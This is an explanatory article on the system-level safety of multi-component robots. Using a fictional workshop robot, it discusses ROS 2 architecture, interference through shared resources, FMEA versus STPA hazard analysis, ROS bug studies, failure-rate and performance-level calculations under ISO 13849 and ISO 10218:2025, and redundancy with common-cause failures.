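# Whole-robot safety: how the weakest component, the communication links and shared resources limit it

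## What a multi-component robot is and what it means for the whole to be safe

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes a response and moves. Almost all robots combine several devices. A factory or hospital robot contains cameras and laser scanners, motors with their own electronics, one or more computers, a network connecting them, a battery, and many separate programs, often from different suppliers who each test their own product. Here, a component is any part with its own function and interface, such as a sensor, software module, computer, network link or motor drive. Whole-robot safety is about whether the assembled machine keeps people from harm when all its components run together.

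The common belief that a multi-component robot is only as safe as its weakest component is partly right. If the robot needs a scanner, a controller and a set of brakes to stop in time, it cannot stop more reliably than the weakest of them allows, and it is usually less reliable than that because any of the three can fail. But a robot made of sound components can still do harm if they interfere with one another, and arranging the components well can keep a poor one from hurting anybody.

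### Nodes and topics

The usual way to organise a robot's software comes from the Robot Operating System (ROS), which is a set of libraries, tools and conventions rather than an operating system. Its second generation, ROS 2, is the de facto standard for professional and industrial robots, according to *Augmented Reality Interfaces for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026). *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) describes how engineers split the job into functionally independent pieces, such as device drivers, perception, control, and the executive programs that decide what to do next. The pieces run separately and share data through explicit messages.

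Each piece is a node, ideally with one logical task. Nodes publish messages on named channels called topics, and other nodes subscribe to those topics to receive them. For example, a camera driver might publish pictures on one topic, and a detector might subscribe to it and publish a list of people on another. According to the ROS 2 documentation's *Topics* page, all subscribers to a topic receive whatever any publisher puts on it, and a subscriber generally does not know which node sent a message. An engineer can therefore swap one camera driver for another, or attach a recorder, without changing the other nodes.

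ROS 2 nodes can also communicate through services and actions. A service is a request with a reply. An action is a longer job, such as driving across a hall, that reports progress and can be cancelled. Nodes also have parameters, which are settings that a user or another node can change while the robot is running (*Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?*, 2026).

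The layout has costs. Macenski and colleagues concede that because nodes exchange messages asynchronously, without waiting for one another, it is harder to make the robot execute the same steps at predictable times. Another cost is that a diagram of nodes and topics leaves out where the nodes run. According to the ROS 2 documentation's *Nodes* page, they can be in one process, in several processes or on different machines, and an engineer may well put several in one process to save resources or reduce delay. The diagram shows which node sends what to which, but not which nodes compete for the same processor or would go down together in a crash.

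### An invented robot

The robot in the table below and its numbers are fictional. It is a wheeled base with an arm, and it carries parts around a workshop where people stand at benches or walk at up to 1.6 m/s. It drives at up to 1.0 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², so from full speed it needs half a second and 0.25 m to stop.

| Component | Where it runs | Task | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner | Own electronics | Measures distances around the base, at shin height | One sweep every 40 ms |
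| Safety controller | Own small computer | Orders a stop if anything is within 1.5 m of the base | Checks every 20 ms |
| Drives | Own electronics | Turn the wheels, move the arm, brake | Brake within 20 ms of a stop order |
| Camera | Own electronics | Takes pictures of the space ahead | One picture every 50 ms |
| Person detector (learned) | Main computer | Finds people in the pictures | 80 ms per picture |
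| Planner | Main computer | Chooses a path | New path every 100 ms |
| Motion controller | Main computer | Turns the path into drive commands | Every 10 ms |
| Operator's app | Tablet, with a server program on the main computer | Shows video, accepts commands | Irregular |

Two chains of components control the wheels and the arm. The protective chain runs from the laser scanner through the safety controller to the drives. It performs the robot's main safety function, which is to stop when someone comes within 1.5 m. A safety function is an action that keeps people from harm, together with every component it needs. The general chain runs from the camera through the person detector, planner and motion controller to the same drives. It carries out the robot's work and normally steers the robot around people well before the scanner would trigger a stop. If the two chains conflict, a stop order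 overrides a drive command.

The person detector is a learned component whose behaviour came from training data and has no complete specification. The app also matters to safety because its server program shares the main computer with the detector and the planner, and its traffic shares the onboard network with everything else, including stop orders. One network is cheaper than two, but messages may have to wait on it. When a person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s, the gap between them shrinks by 26 cm for every tenth of a second a message waits.

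### From fault to failure

People often use fault, error and failure loosely, which causes confusion in a machine of many parts because a failure in one part can create a problem in the next. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes the three terms. A fault is the underlying defect. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. A failure is the event in which a component or system begins to deliver wrong service to whoever relies on it.

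Suppose the code that packs the detector's results into a message has room for only eight people. This fault lies dormant for months because the camera rarely has more than six people in view. Then nine visitors come in, and the ninth entry overwrites the first, which held the nearest person. The list in the detector's memory is now wrong, which is an error, but nothing outside the detector has changed yet. The detector fails when it publishes the list. For the planner, that failure is an external fault. It causes an error in the planner's map, which shows an empty aisle where someone is standing, and then a failure when the planner outputs a path through that person. The motion controller, which is working correctly, follows the path.

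The chain can break at several points. According to Avižienis and colleagues, whether an error becomes a failure depends on the system's structure, especially any redundancy, and on its behaviour, since it may never use the wrong value or may overwrite it first. If one visitor steps behind a pillar before the planner next reads the list, the detector publishes a correct list and the error disappears without a trace, which makes such faults hard to find. If nobody steps away, the scanner detects a pair of legs at 1.5 m and the safety controller stops the robot, so the robot fails to deliver its part but nobody is hurt.

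This vocabulary is harder to apply to learned components. If the detector misses a crouching person, there may be no faulty line of code, and the specification may not mention crouching. The miss is still a failure under the definitions of Avižienis and colleagues, who define failure against what the system is for and recognise that the specification itself can be faulty. Which fault caused the miss is a matter of judgement and may remain so. The textbook chapter *Safety*, written for engineers who put machine learning into products, concludes that designers should treat every learned model as an unreliable component and ask what happens when it is wrong.

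### Reliable robots and safe robots

Dependability is the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. Avižienis and colleagues use it as an umbrella term for availability (readiness for correct service), reliability (continuity of correct service), safety (absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings), integrity (absence of improper alterations) and maintainability. Of these attributes, people most often confuse reliability and safety.

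A robot can be dangerous even when every component works. Suppose the example robot picks up a pipe that sticks out 1.6 m beyond its base. The scanner works, the safety controller orders a stop exactly when a person's legs come within 1.5 m of the base, and the brakes hold. The robot can deliver a thousand pipes without a breakdown, but the end of the pipe reaches a person in its way before the controller orders the stop. Conversely, a robot with dust on its scanner window may stop unnecessarily thirty times a shift, which makes it nearly useless for carrying parts, but it doesn't hit anyone.

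Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* describes an industrial counterpart to the pipe, a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while releasing toxic material into its surroundings. Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety", and the two cases above support this for a whole robot. On the protective route, however, the components behind a safety function must perform that function reliably. A stop that fails when someone steps in front of the robot is unsafe because it is unreliable.

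Effort spent on reliability can also be misdirected. In Leveson's example, a stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but at a higher pressure when it does. The chapter *Safety* adds that a relief valve can make a tank with thinner walls safer than a stronger tank without one. Retraining the person detector to miss fewer people is like thickening the walls. It is worth doing, but the remaining misses are as dangerous as before. The scanner and its stop act like the relief valve by limiting the harm when the detector misses someone.

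The two goals sometimes conflict. If the engineers set the scanner to ignore small, brief readings, dust will no longer stop the robot, but the scanner may also miss a thin ankle at the edge of its field. Most robots have a safe state, a condition they can enter and stay in without endangering anyone. For this robot, it is standing still with the brakes on. Each unnecessary stop reduces working time, and stopping is not always safe. If the arm has pinned somebody against a bench, locked brakes keep them there. Leveson describes the same difficulty with automated train doors, which must stay shut unless the train is standing at a platform but must open anywhere in an emergency. No component supplier can resolve such a conflict, because it exists only in the complete system and its surroundings.

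### Where guarantees for the whole break down

In *Composing Safe Systems*, John Rushby (2011) distinguishes properties that need to hold most of the time from properties that need to hold all the time. People tolerate a laptop that locks up now and then, but not a car that fails to stop. Rushby thinks engineers are quite good at predicting a system's "most of the time" properties from its components, but worse at predicting its "all the time" properties. When an "all the time" property fails, investigators generally find that components interacted in a way nobody expected.

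For the invented robot, "brings the part within five minutes" is of the first kind and "never drives into a person who is standing still" is of the second. Ten thousand uneventful runs are good evidence that the robot is punctual, but much weaker evidence about how it handles a rare combination of nine visitors, a busy network and a dirty scanner window. Rushby reports a field's experience rather than accident counts. "All the time" is also a target, because Avižienis and colleagues stress that faults are unavoidable and no system is ever totally safe. An engineer can only argue about how close a robot comes.

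Rushby sorts the unexpected interactions into two classes. In one, components affect each other along a path that nobody foresaw. For example, when the operator opens live video on the tablet, the video can fill the onboard network and delay the scanner's readings to the safety controller, even though no diagram showed an arrow from the tablet to the scanner. Adjustable parameters can also open such a path, as when a maintenance tool raises the planner's speed limit and leaves it there.

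The other class involves new behaviour on a familiar path. Suppose the team replaces the person detector. The old one reported distances from the front edge of the base, and the new one reports them from the camera, 0.4 m further back. The planner now receives a distance of 1.9 m when the true gap is 1.5 m, even though both detectors may have passed every test their makers ran. ROS 2 enforces the type of each field in a message, but according to its documentation, no automated mechanism ensures that the receiver interprets the number correctly.

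The distinction matters because an engineer can close an unwanted path, but has to keep a wanted one open and check what travels along it. In older aircraft, as Rushby describes them, the autopilot and the flight management system each had their own computers. A faulty autopilot could therefore pass on wrong values, but the flight management system's computer kept running and could still exchange messages with other equipment. In modern aircraft, many critical functions share computers and networks, and designers have had to restore the separation with partitions, which are shares of a computer or network that other components cannot overwrite or use up. The invented robot's components also share a computer and a network, but it has no partitions.

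The sociologist Charles Perrow, writing after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, took a more pessimistic view. He argued that some systems will have accidents whatever their engineers do, because their parts interact in ways that people cannot foresee or quickly understand, and depend on each other so tightly that trouble spreads before anyone can act. He also argued that added safeguards bring new accidents because they add complexity. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree that these properties cause accidents but reject the conclusion that the accidents are inevitable. They reply that Perrow considered only redundancy as a remedy, and that engineers can also simplify a system or make its parts less dependent on each other. Their example is air traffic control, which is safe largely because its designers split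 the airspace into separate sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake.

The reply seems right but incomplete. Dulac and colleagues rank protection systems, along with redundancy, among the least effective and most expensive ways to make something safe, well behind removing the hazard. On that view, the workshop should first ask whether the robot needs to drive at 1.0 m/s near people, or whether the tablet needs to be on the same network as the stop order, and only then rely on the protective route. But the workshop cannot remove the hazard altogether if the robot works among people, so it will still need a good protective route.

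### Why aviation regulators certify the whole aircraft

Rushby also cites unexpected interaction to explain why regulators examine complete systems and not their components. He says the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only airplanes and engines because it has to consider how components behave together in a specific system.

The FAA does approve smaller parts, but only in a limited sense. Its *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)* page describes minimum performance standards for particular types of part, which apply regardless of where the part will go. A manufacturer whose part meets the standard receives an authorization to make it, but not to install it. To install it, someone must show that the part meets the requirements of a particular aircraft model and obtain a separate approval. Engines have certificates of their own, but according to the FAA's *Installation Requirements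 for Aircraft Engines*, a certified engine must still meet the installation requirements of the aircraft that will carry it.

Approving parts separately is still useful because it settles what each part does by itself, so the people who examine the aircraft can concentrate on how the parts fit together. Similarly, a laser scanner's safety certificate can cover how quickly the scanner detects a leg and how it responds to a fault in its own electronics, but it cannot cover a 1.6 m pipe in the robot's gripper or a tablet that streams video over the cable that carries the stop order.

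## Mapping how one component can disturb another

Two components interfere when one disturbs the other through something they share, as when video on the operator's tablet delays the scanner's readings. To find such cases before the robot operates around people, an engineer needs a map of them. The engineer first maps the messages that components send each other on purpose, then adds everything else they share, which takes longer.

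### Drawing the map

ROS tools can produce much of the message map. The tool rqt shows which nodes exist and how topics connect them. In *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) advise developers to check this graph against their intentions whenever they change the connections. A single snapshot is not enough, because some connections are temporary. On the invented robot, the video connection exists only while an operator is watching, and a maintenance tool appears only when a technician plugs in a laptop.

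Engineers can also analyse the source code without starting the robot. Chen and colleagues point to the program ROSDiscover, which detects incomplete connections, such as a node that subscribes to a topic to which no node publishes. It needs further work to catch mistakes that leave no connection incomplete, such as a planner that subscribes to the wrong one of two cameras.

The invented robot's message map has eight arrows if we treat the app and its server as one component and leave out status reports. The camera sends pictures to the detector and the app. The detector reports people to the planner, and the app passes the operator's commands to the planner. The planner sends paths to the motion controller, which commands the drives. On the protective route, the scanner sends distances to the safety controller, which sends stop orders to the drives. The scanner, safety controller and drives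 have their own electronics, so a ROS tool may miss the last two arrows, and the engineer has to copy them from the wiring diagram.

Next, the engineer lists what each component needs to work: processor time, memory, power, a clock, the network, sensor data, settings, a firm mounting, a clear view, and people who behave as expected. The engineer then regroups the list by item to see which components use each one. If two or more components share an item, the engineer assumes that each could disturb the others until someone shows that it can't. For example, four programs share the main computer, which gives twelve ordered pairs in which one program could slow down or crash another. The message map has arrows for only three of those pairs.

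Most of the added paths will be harmless, but the engineer should cross one off only for a stated reason, such as a limit the operating system enforces. Never having seen a path cause a disturbance is a weak reason when the rare cases are the dangerous ones.

The table lists the hidden paths on the invented robot, assuming that one battery powers everything and that the planner and the safety controller both read the robot's dimensions from the same settings file.

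| What components share | How a disturbance could travel | Route it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor | Preparing video for the tablet takes processor time, and the motion controller misses its 10 ms cycle | General |
| Main memory | The detector uses more and more memory until the operating system shuts down the motion controller | General |
| Clock | A clock correction makes half-second-old detections look new, although a person may have come 1.3 m closer since | General |
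| Camera | The operator changes the exposure for a better video picture, and the detector receives blurred images | General |
| Onboard network | Video traffic delays scanner readings and stop orders | Both |
| Battery | The wheels and arm start together, the voltage dips, and the scanner and main computer restart | Both |
| Settings file | Someone enters the wrong length for the base, so the planner and the safety controller both misjudge the gap to a person | Both |
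| The robot's body | A part hanging from the gripper blocks the view of the camera and the scanner | Both |
| People nearby | Workers get used to the robot steering around them and stop looking up | Both |

The last five rows matter most because the protective route exists to catch the general route's errors, and it cannot do so if one event disables both (a common-cause failure). By contrast, an overloaded main processor cannot slow down the safety controller, because the controller has its own computer.

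Chen and colleagues describe real faults that spread in similar ways. In Navigation2, a widely used set of ROS programs for driving mobile robots, one node repeatedly joined and left the scheduler that runs its code, which used a great deal of processor time. In MoveIt2, which plans the movements of robot arms, a setup assigned the same joint to several controllers. They competed for it, and control of the joint failed. The shared resource in that case was a motor, which people easily forget to list because they think of motors as the end of the chain.

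### Starting from a broken part or from an unsafe command

A map shows where a disturbance could travel, but not which disturbances would hurt someone. Two established methods identify the harmful ones, one by working forward from a disturbance and the other by working backward from an injury.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, set it out in five steps. The analyst divides the system into components, states what each one is for, lists the ways it could fail with their causes and effects, scores each failure, and chooses countermeasures. In their version the score, called the risk priority number, is

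severity × probability × difficulty of detection,

with each factor between 1 and 5, so the result lies between 1 and 125.

An analyst assessing the invented robot's network cable might write that it carries stop orders, that a loose connector could keep it from delivering them, and that the robot would then drive into somebody. With a severity of 5, a probability of 2 and a detection score of 2, the three scores multiply to 20, and the analyst might ask for a locking connector. Similar rows cover a dead scanner, a frozen safety controller and worn brakes.

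FMEA scores can mislead when a failure is severe but very unlikely, as Sulaman and colleagues concede. In their analysis, an attacker who impersonates a measuring device gets the highest severity rating but only 15 points out of 125, because they judged the attack very unlikely. Analysts using FMEA also consider one cause at a time, so they can miss an accident that needs two small problems together.

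Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the commands. Its premise is that components can cause an accident through their interactions even if none of them has failed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) summarises its four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios. For the invented robot, the purpose is to prevent injuries. The control structure is a diagram of who commands whom and what feedback they receive, so it includes the operator as well as the safety controller. An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular situation, and a loss scenario explains how that could happen.

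To find unsafe control actions, the analyst considers each command in turn and asks what happens if it is missing, if the controller gives it in the wrong situation, or if the timing is wrong. For commands that last, *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) adds the cases in which a controller applies them too long or stops them too soon. The stop order can be unsafe in at least four ways:

- The safety controller gives no stop order although someone is within 1.5 m.
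- It gives one while the arm has somebody pinned against a bench.
- It gives one too late.
- It withdraws the order too soon, because the person has stepped onto a pallet and the scanner, at shin height, no longer sees their legs.

Now suppose the analyst asks how the stop order could be late. If the operator opens the video, its images fill the network and the stop order waits 300 ms behind them. The person and the robot are approaching each other at 2.6 m/s, so the 1.5 m gap between them shrinks by 0.78 m during the wait, to 0.72 m. While the robot brakes, it travels another 0.25 m and the person walks another 0.8 m. That totals 1.05 m, more than the remaining gap, so the robot is still moving when they meet.

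Nothing has broken in this scenario. The app shows the video the operator asked for, the network delivers messages in the order they arrive, and the safety controller decides on time. An FMEA could still include a row for a slow network. The FMEA by Sulaman and colleagues has one for poor communication performance, with a potential crash as its effect, but it gives a software defect as the cause and a performance test as the countermeasure. The invented robot has no defect to repair, so the team instead needs a machine-wide rule that no other traffic may delay a stop order beyond a fixed time.

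STPA also has gaps. According to Sulaman and colleagues, it has no step for scoring hazards. It leads an analyst to ask why the brakes might not respond, but it doesn't examine each part of the brake assembly. Somebody still has to do that part-by-part analysis for the protective route, because that route must work every time.

### Which method finds more

Sulaman and colleagues tried both methods on a car system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not react. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, with 13 in common, for a total of 30. This does not show that each method finds hazards the other misses, because a different person did each analysis and, as Sulaman and colleagues acknowledge, two analysts are likely to produce different lists anyway. They also did not intend a quantitative comparison. The difference in causes was clearer, as the STPA listed them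 in more detail and covered delayed communication more thoroughly.

In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), participants who used STPA scored 12% higher on effectiveness than those who used FMEA, and took 22 minutes longer on average. This modest advantage may not carry over to a team that knows its robot well.

Studies on robots have mostly tested other pairs of methods or a single one. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) compared a workshop of a safety analyst and robotics experts with a method in which an analyst considers how each step in diagrams of the robot's use could deviate from the plan. On an assistive robot for patients, the second method revealed every hazard from the workshop and some new ones, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. However, the analyst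 who applied it seems to have taken part in the workshop, so finding the earlier hazards again is unsurprising.

Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, combined STPA with a method called SHARD on MammoBot, a two-armed research robot that supports patients with weak upper bodies during breast X-rays. In SHARD, analysts ask what would happen if the robot left out a step, did it without a reason, did it early or late, or used a wrong value. The team applied STPA only to the actions of patients and radiographers, so their results cannot show which method finds more hazards. They found that many hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misreading of the robot's state, without any component failing. For example, a radiographer may trigger the X-ray before the patient is holding still. They therefore added a requirement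 that the system wait for a stable posture before it allows the arms to move or the X-ray to start, so that the radiographer's timing matters less.

*An STPA Safety Analysis Case Study of a Collaborative Robot Application* (Adriaensen and Pintelon, 2021) notes that the standards for robots that work alongside people do not prescribe a particular safety analysis method. *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot* (Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues, 2023), which also analysed a mobile robot, found that real-world examples and practical guidance on STPA were still scarce.

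The main reason to choose STPA is that it looks directly for hazards that involve no broken part, such as the stop order above, and a robot's worst surprises may be of this kind. The evidence here doesn't justify choosing it for the number of hazards it finds. It makes sense to apply STPA first to the few commands that can hurt someone, and then FMEA to every component those commands depend on.

### What goes wrong in real ROS software

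Chen and colleagues studied which interactions fail in practice, using ten popular open-source ROS projects that covered driving, arms, drones, cameras and motor control. They collected the projects' 1,402 closed issues and code changes labelled as bugs, searched them for words such as "topic", "callback" and "hardware", and read the results. This confirmed 364 interaction bugs, meaning bugs in the exchange between components or between the robot and its surroundings. They then studied a random third of these, 121 bugs, in detail.

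Of the 121 bugs, 83 arose between software modules, 18 between software and hardware, and 20 between the robot and its environment. Twenty-three of the software bugs were wiring errors. In eight of these, developers had given the two ends of a connection different names. For example, if a scanner publishes on a topic called "laser_scan" and the mapping program listens on "scan", both programs run but no data arrives. Another seven involved the prefixes that ROS uses to group names. In the remaining eight, developers had created nodes or connections wrongly or not at all. Half of the hardware bugs came from managing devices poorly, such as using one before starting it. Nearly half of the environmental bugs were in collision detection.

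Chen and colleagues could determine the effects of 86 bugs. Software crashes were the most common, with 27 cases. In seven cases the robot could not properly end what it was doing. In one of these, a program failed to handle an error, and the robot kept carrying out its last speed command. In a similar case, which Chen and colleagues describe separately from these counts, a user pressed "cancel" while a robot was driving. The request crashed the control module, and the robot kept moving even after it had hit an obstacle. Both cases happened in Navigation2. An FMEA that records only "control module crashes" is incomplete, because the danger lies in what the drives do when commands stop coming. On the invented robot, the safety controller could still stop the drives if somebody came within 1.5 m, provided the stop order got through.

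These numbers can't be used to calculate how often robots hurt people, because nobody recorded how many hours the software had run, how many robots used it, or whether anyone was hurt. The share of interaction bugs (364 of 1,402, or about 26%) also depends on the search words, since the search would have missed reports that described such bugs differently. Chen and colleagues also excluded reports that were unclear or had no fix. Those probably include a disproportionate number about interference through a shared processor or battery, which is hard to reproduce. The study is more useful as a checklist. In well-maintained projects, 23 of 121 interaction bugs were wiring errors, so a team should compare its own wiring with the design before looking for subtler faults.

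Chen and colleagues summarise three other ROS studies that add to the checklist. Timperley and colleagues classified general bugs in seven ROS-based systems. Canelas and colleagues (2024) studied wrong settings and assessed whether existing methods could detect them. Fischer-Nielsen and colleagues (2020) examined dependency bugs, in which software refers incorrectly to outside software it needs. The table could also include a row for shared software libraries, because two nodes that exchange no messages may rely on the same library, and an update that suits one may break the other.

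### Ranking the components

No team can examine every component with equal care. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (Luckcuck et al., 2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous environments, recommends ranking components by criticality, the level of assurance against failure that each one needs. The team should then use the strongest methods on the most critical components. These include formal methods, which prove mathematically that a design or program has a required property. Proofs take a lot of work, but the ranking lets a team limit them to critical components, such as a small speed limiter, instead of the whole robot.

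A first ranking of the invented robot's components by function puts the scanner, safety controller and drives at the top because they perform the main safety function. The motion controller, planner and detector follow, and the app comes last because it only shows video and passes on requests. The map, however, shows that the app can disturb the stop order through the network. The team therefore has to check the app about as strictly as the safety controller or limit how much of the network it can use. Limiting its network use is likely to be cheaper and allows the app to return to the bottom of the list.

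The ranking can also change with the job. The person detector doesn't seem critical as long as the scanner catches its mistakes. But when the robot carries the 1.6 m pipe, the scanner stops it too late, and the detector becomes the main protection for people in front of the robot. A team that ranks only components will leave out the settings file because it isn't a component, even though one wrong number in it can affect both routes.

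A ranking is therefore only as reliable as the map behind it, and nobody can prove that a map is complete. STPA and the bug studies help fill in the map, and fault-injection tests, which deliberately cause faults, can overturn the ranking a team expected. Luckcuck and colleagues also advise assessing every hardware or software change against the original design and its verification evidence. That assessment should include the map, since a new gripper or a video upgrade can add a path without changing any messages.

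The team can also make safety depend less on the map. If the scanner, safety controller and drives had their own cable and a separate power supply for their electronics, video traffic and voltage dips on the main battery would no longer reach them. An overlooked path among the other components could still spoil a delivery, but fewer such paths could stop the brakes from working.

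## Calculating the limit that the weakest component sets

The protective route can stop the robot only if four components work: the laser scanner, the network link that carries its readings and the stop orders, the safety controller, and the drives. Engineers call this a series arrangement. Its reliability is easy to calculate if the components fail independently, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change how likely another is to fail.

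### The series rule

The reliability of a component is the probability that it works throughout a given period. If a function needs every component and they fail independently, its reliability is the product of theirs:

R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

No component's reliability is greater than 1, so the product of the reliabilities can't exceed the smallest of them. Two components at 0.99 and one at 0.90 give 0.88, slightly less than the weakest component's 0.90. The number of components also matters. Twenty components at 0.99 give 0.82, which is worse than the three-component chain with one poor component.

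Failure rates are handier when failures are rare. A component that fails at a constant rate of λ per hour survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). Multiplying these probabilities adds the exponents, so the rates add:

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ

A constant failure rate means a five-year-old component is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. This assumption is reasonable for electronics in mid-life but less so for brakes, which wear. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report on these calculations, lists constant failure rates and subsystems in series among its basic assumptions.

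A safety calculation counts only dangerous failures, those that would keep the robot from stopping when it should, and excludes any that a monitor catches in time. For example, a scanner fails dangerously if it freezes and keeps sending its last scan of an empty floor. If it stops sending data and the safety controller responds by stopping the robot, work is interrupted but nobody gets hurt, so the failure isn't counted. The standards call the result PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

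### Performance levels and integrity levels

ISO 13849-1 converts this frequency into performance levels (PL) from a to e, and IEC 62061 converts it into safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 3. Engineers can specify these levels and inspectors can check them. The PL limits below come from Certifico's *EN ISO 13849 Sicurezza Sistemi di Comando* (2025), an Italian guide to the 2023 edition.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding integrity level |
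|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 |
| e | Below 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 |

The current edition of ISO 13849-1 is from 2023, and IEC 62061 dates from 2021. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2024) sells IEC 62061 with its first amendment included, and a five-page second amendment followed (IEC, 2026). Attempts to merge the two standards failed, but according to Pilz's *Functional safety*, engineers may now use a subsystem developed under one standard in a safety function designed under the other.

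A level depends not only on the failure rate but also on how the designers arranged the hardware, how much of it checks itself, and how carefully they developed the software. Both standards therefore have a second rule: a safety function can't be rated higher than its lowest-rated subsystem. The engineer finds the level that corresponds to the summed failure rate and the lowest level among the subsystems, then uses the lower of the two. Because the subsystems' failure rates add up, the whole function can be rated lower than its weakest subsystem.

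### The protective route in figures

The invented robot's protective route has these failure rates:

| Component | Dangerous failures per hour | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 54% |
| Drives | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 36% |
| Safety controller | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 9% |
| Network link | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1% |
| Whole route | 1.11 × 10⁻⁷ | 100% |

Each component is below 10⁻⁷, a rate low enough for PL e, but the route as a whole reaches only PL d.

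If the team pays for a controller that fails half as often, the total drops to 1.06 × 10⁻⁷, which is still PL d. Even a controller and a link that never failed would leave exactly 10⁻⁷, and PL e requires less than that. Halving the scanner's failure rate would bring the total down to 8.1 × 10⁻⁸, and halving the drives' rate would bring it to 9.1 × 10⁻⁸. Either total is low enough for PL e, so the money should go to the largest contributors, not necessarily to the single weakest component. The cap still applies after these improvements, so if the supplier developed the drives' software only to the requirements of PL d, the route stays at PL d however small the total becomes.

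A rate of 1.11 × 10⁻⁷ per hour means one dangerous failure in 9 million hours, or about a thousand years of continuous running. A manufacturer with a thousand such robots in continuous use should therefore expect about one a year to lose its protective stop. Someone may be hurt if they step in front of that robot before the loss is discovered.

The sum includes only the kinds of failure covered by the individual rates. The link's 10⁻⁹ covers hardware faults and undetected corruption, but not the delay when a stop command is queued behind the operator's video. None of the improvements in the table above would shorten that delay.

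### What ISO 10218:2025 requires

Whether the robot needs PL e is a separate question. ISO 13849-1 gives a general method for deriving the required level from the risk, but DGUV, the association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that the method applies only where no standard for that kind of machine specifies a level. ISO 10218 does so for industrial robots, and a new edition came out in February 2025.

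For safety-related control functions in general, the 2011 edition required PL d with category 3, meaning that no single fault disables the safety function. The new edition has largely abandoned this blanket rule and gives each safety function its own default, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of the ISO robotics committee. A protective stop and the function that keeps a robot at reduced speed (at most 250 mm/s) both need PL d or SIL 2, while an emergency stop needs only PL c or SIL 1. Designers may deviate from a default if they carry out and document a more extensive risk assessment. Very weak robots, which the standard calls Class I, usually need only PL b. Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few in the old edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

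KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* describes the new minimum differently, as PL d with category 3, SIL 2 with tolerance of one hardware fault, or SIL 2 with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. The two accounts are consistent if KEBA, which makes robot controls, is listing the ways to satisfy a PL d default. Commentators also disagree on how binding the defaults are. For Part 2 of the standard, which covers complete robot applications, IBF Solutions calls the annex of safety functions informative, while IDEC, which makes safety switches, lists an annex on the functions' required performance as normative. For Part 1, which covers the robot itself, the table of contents in ISO's *Robotics* (2025) marks the annex on safety functions as normative. A builder would be wise to treat the defaults as binding. They carry legal weight in the European Union in any case, because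 since 7 September 2026 a robot that complies with the standard is presumed to meet the Machinery Directive's requirements on the points covered.

ISO 10218 covers industrial robot arms, and driving bases have their own standards, so its default is only a guide for a robot on wheels. The invented robot's route meets that default, reaching PL d with a failure rate a quarter of KEBA's figure. The team should spend money on reaching PL e only if its own risk assessment calls for it.

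### How redundancy raises the limit

Unlike the arrangements so far, redundancy can make the chain safer than its parts. Suppose two channels can each stop the robot on their own. Each fails dangerously at a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the limit for PL e, and failures are found only at the yearly test, after T = 8,760 hours.

The probability that a given channel fails during the year is about λT, or 0.0088. If the channels are independent, the probability that both fail is (λT)², or 7.7 × 10⁻⁵. Spread over the hours of the year, that gives

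(λT)² / T = λ²T ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Together, the two poor channels provide a function more than a hundred times better than either one alone. This is the clearest exception to the weakest-component rule, and it depends entirely on the channels failing independently.

Real channels share things, such as a battery. Engineers allow for the resulting common-cause failures with the beta factor, β, the share of a channel's dangerous failures that take out the other channel too. The total becomes approximately

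λ²T + βλ.

With a β of 2%, the second term is 2 × 10⁻⁸, more than twice the first, and the total is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁸. That is still very low, but the usual remedies now achieve little. Testing every month instead of every year cuts the first term to a twelfth but reduces the total by only about a quarter. A third channel would make the first term negligible but, in this simple model, would not change the second. At a β of 10%, the total would be 1.09 × 10⁻⁷, and the pair would miss PL e.

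Common causes dominate once β exceeds λT, which is less than 1% here. The team then gains more by separating the channels than by buying better ones, for instance with different power supplies, mounting positions, or sensors that work on different physical principles. The weak point is then whatever the channels share, which often isn't on the parts list. β is also the least certain number in the formula. Engineers usually estimate it from a checklist of protective measures because they rarely see enough double failures to measure it.

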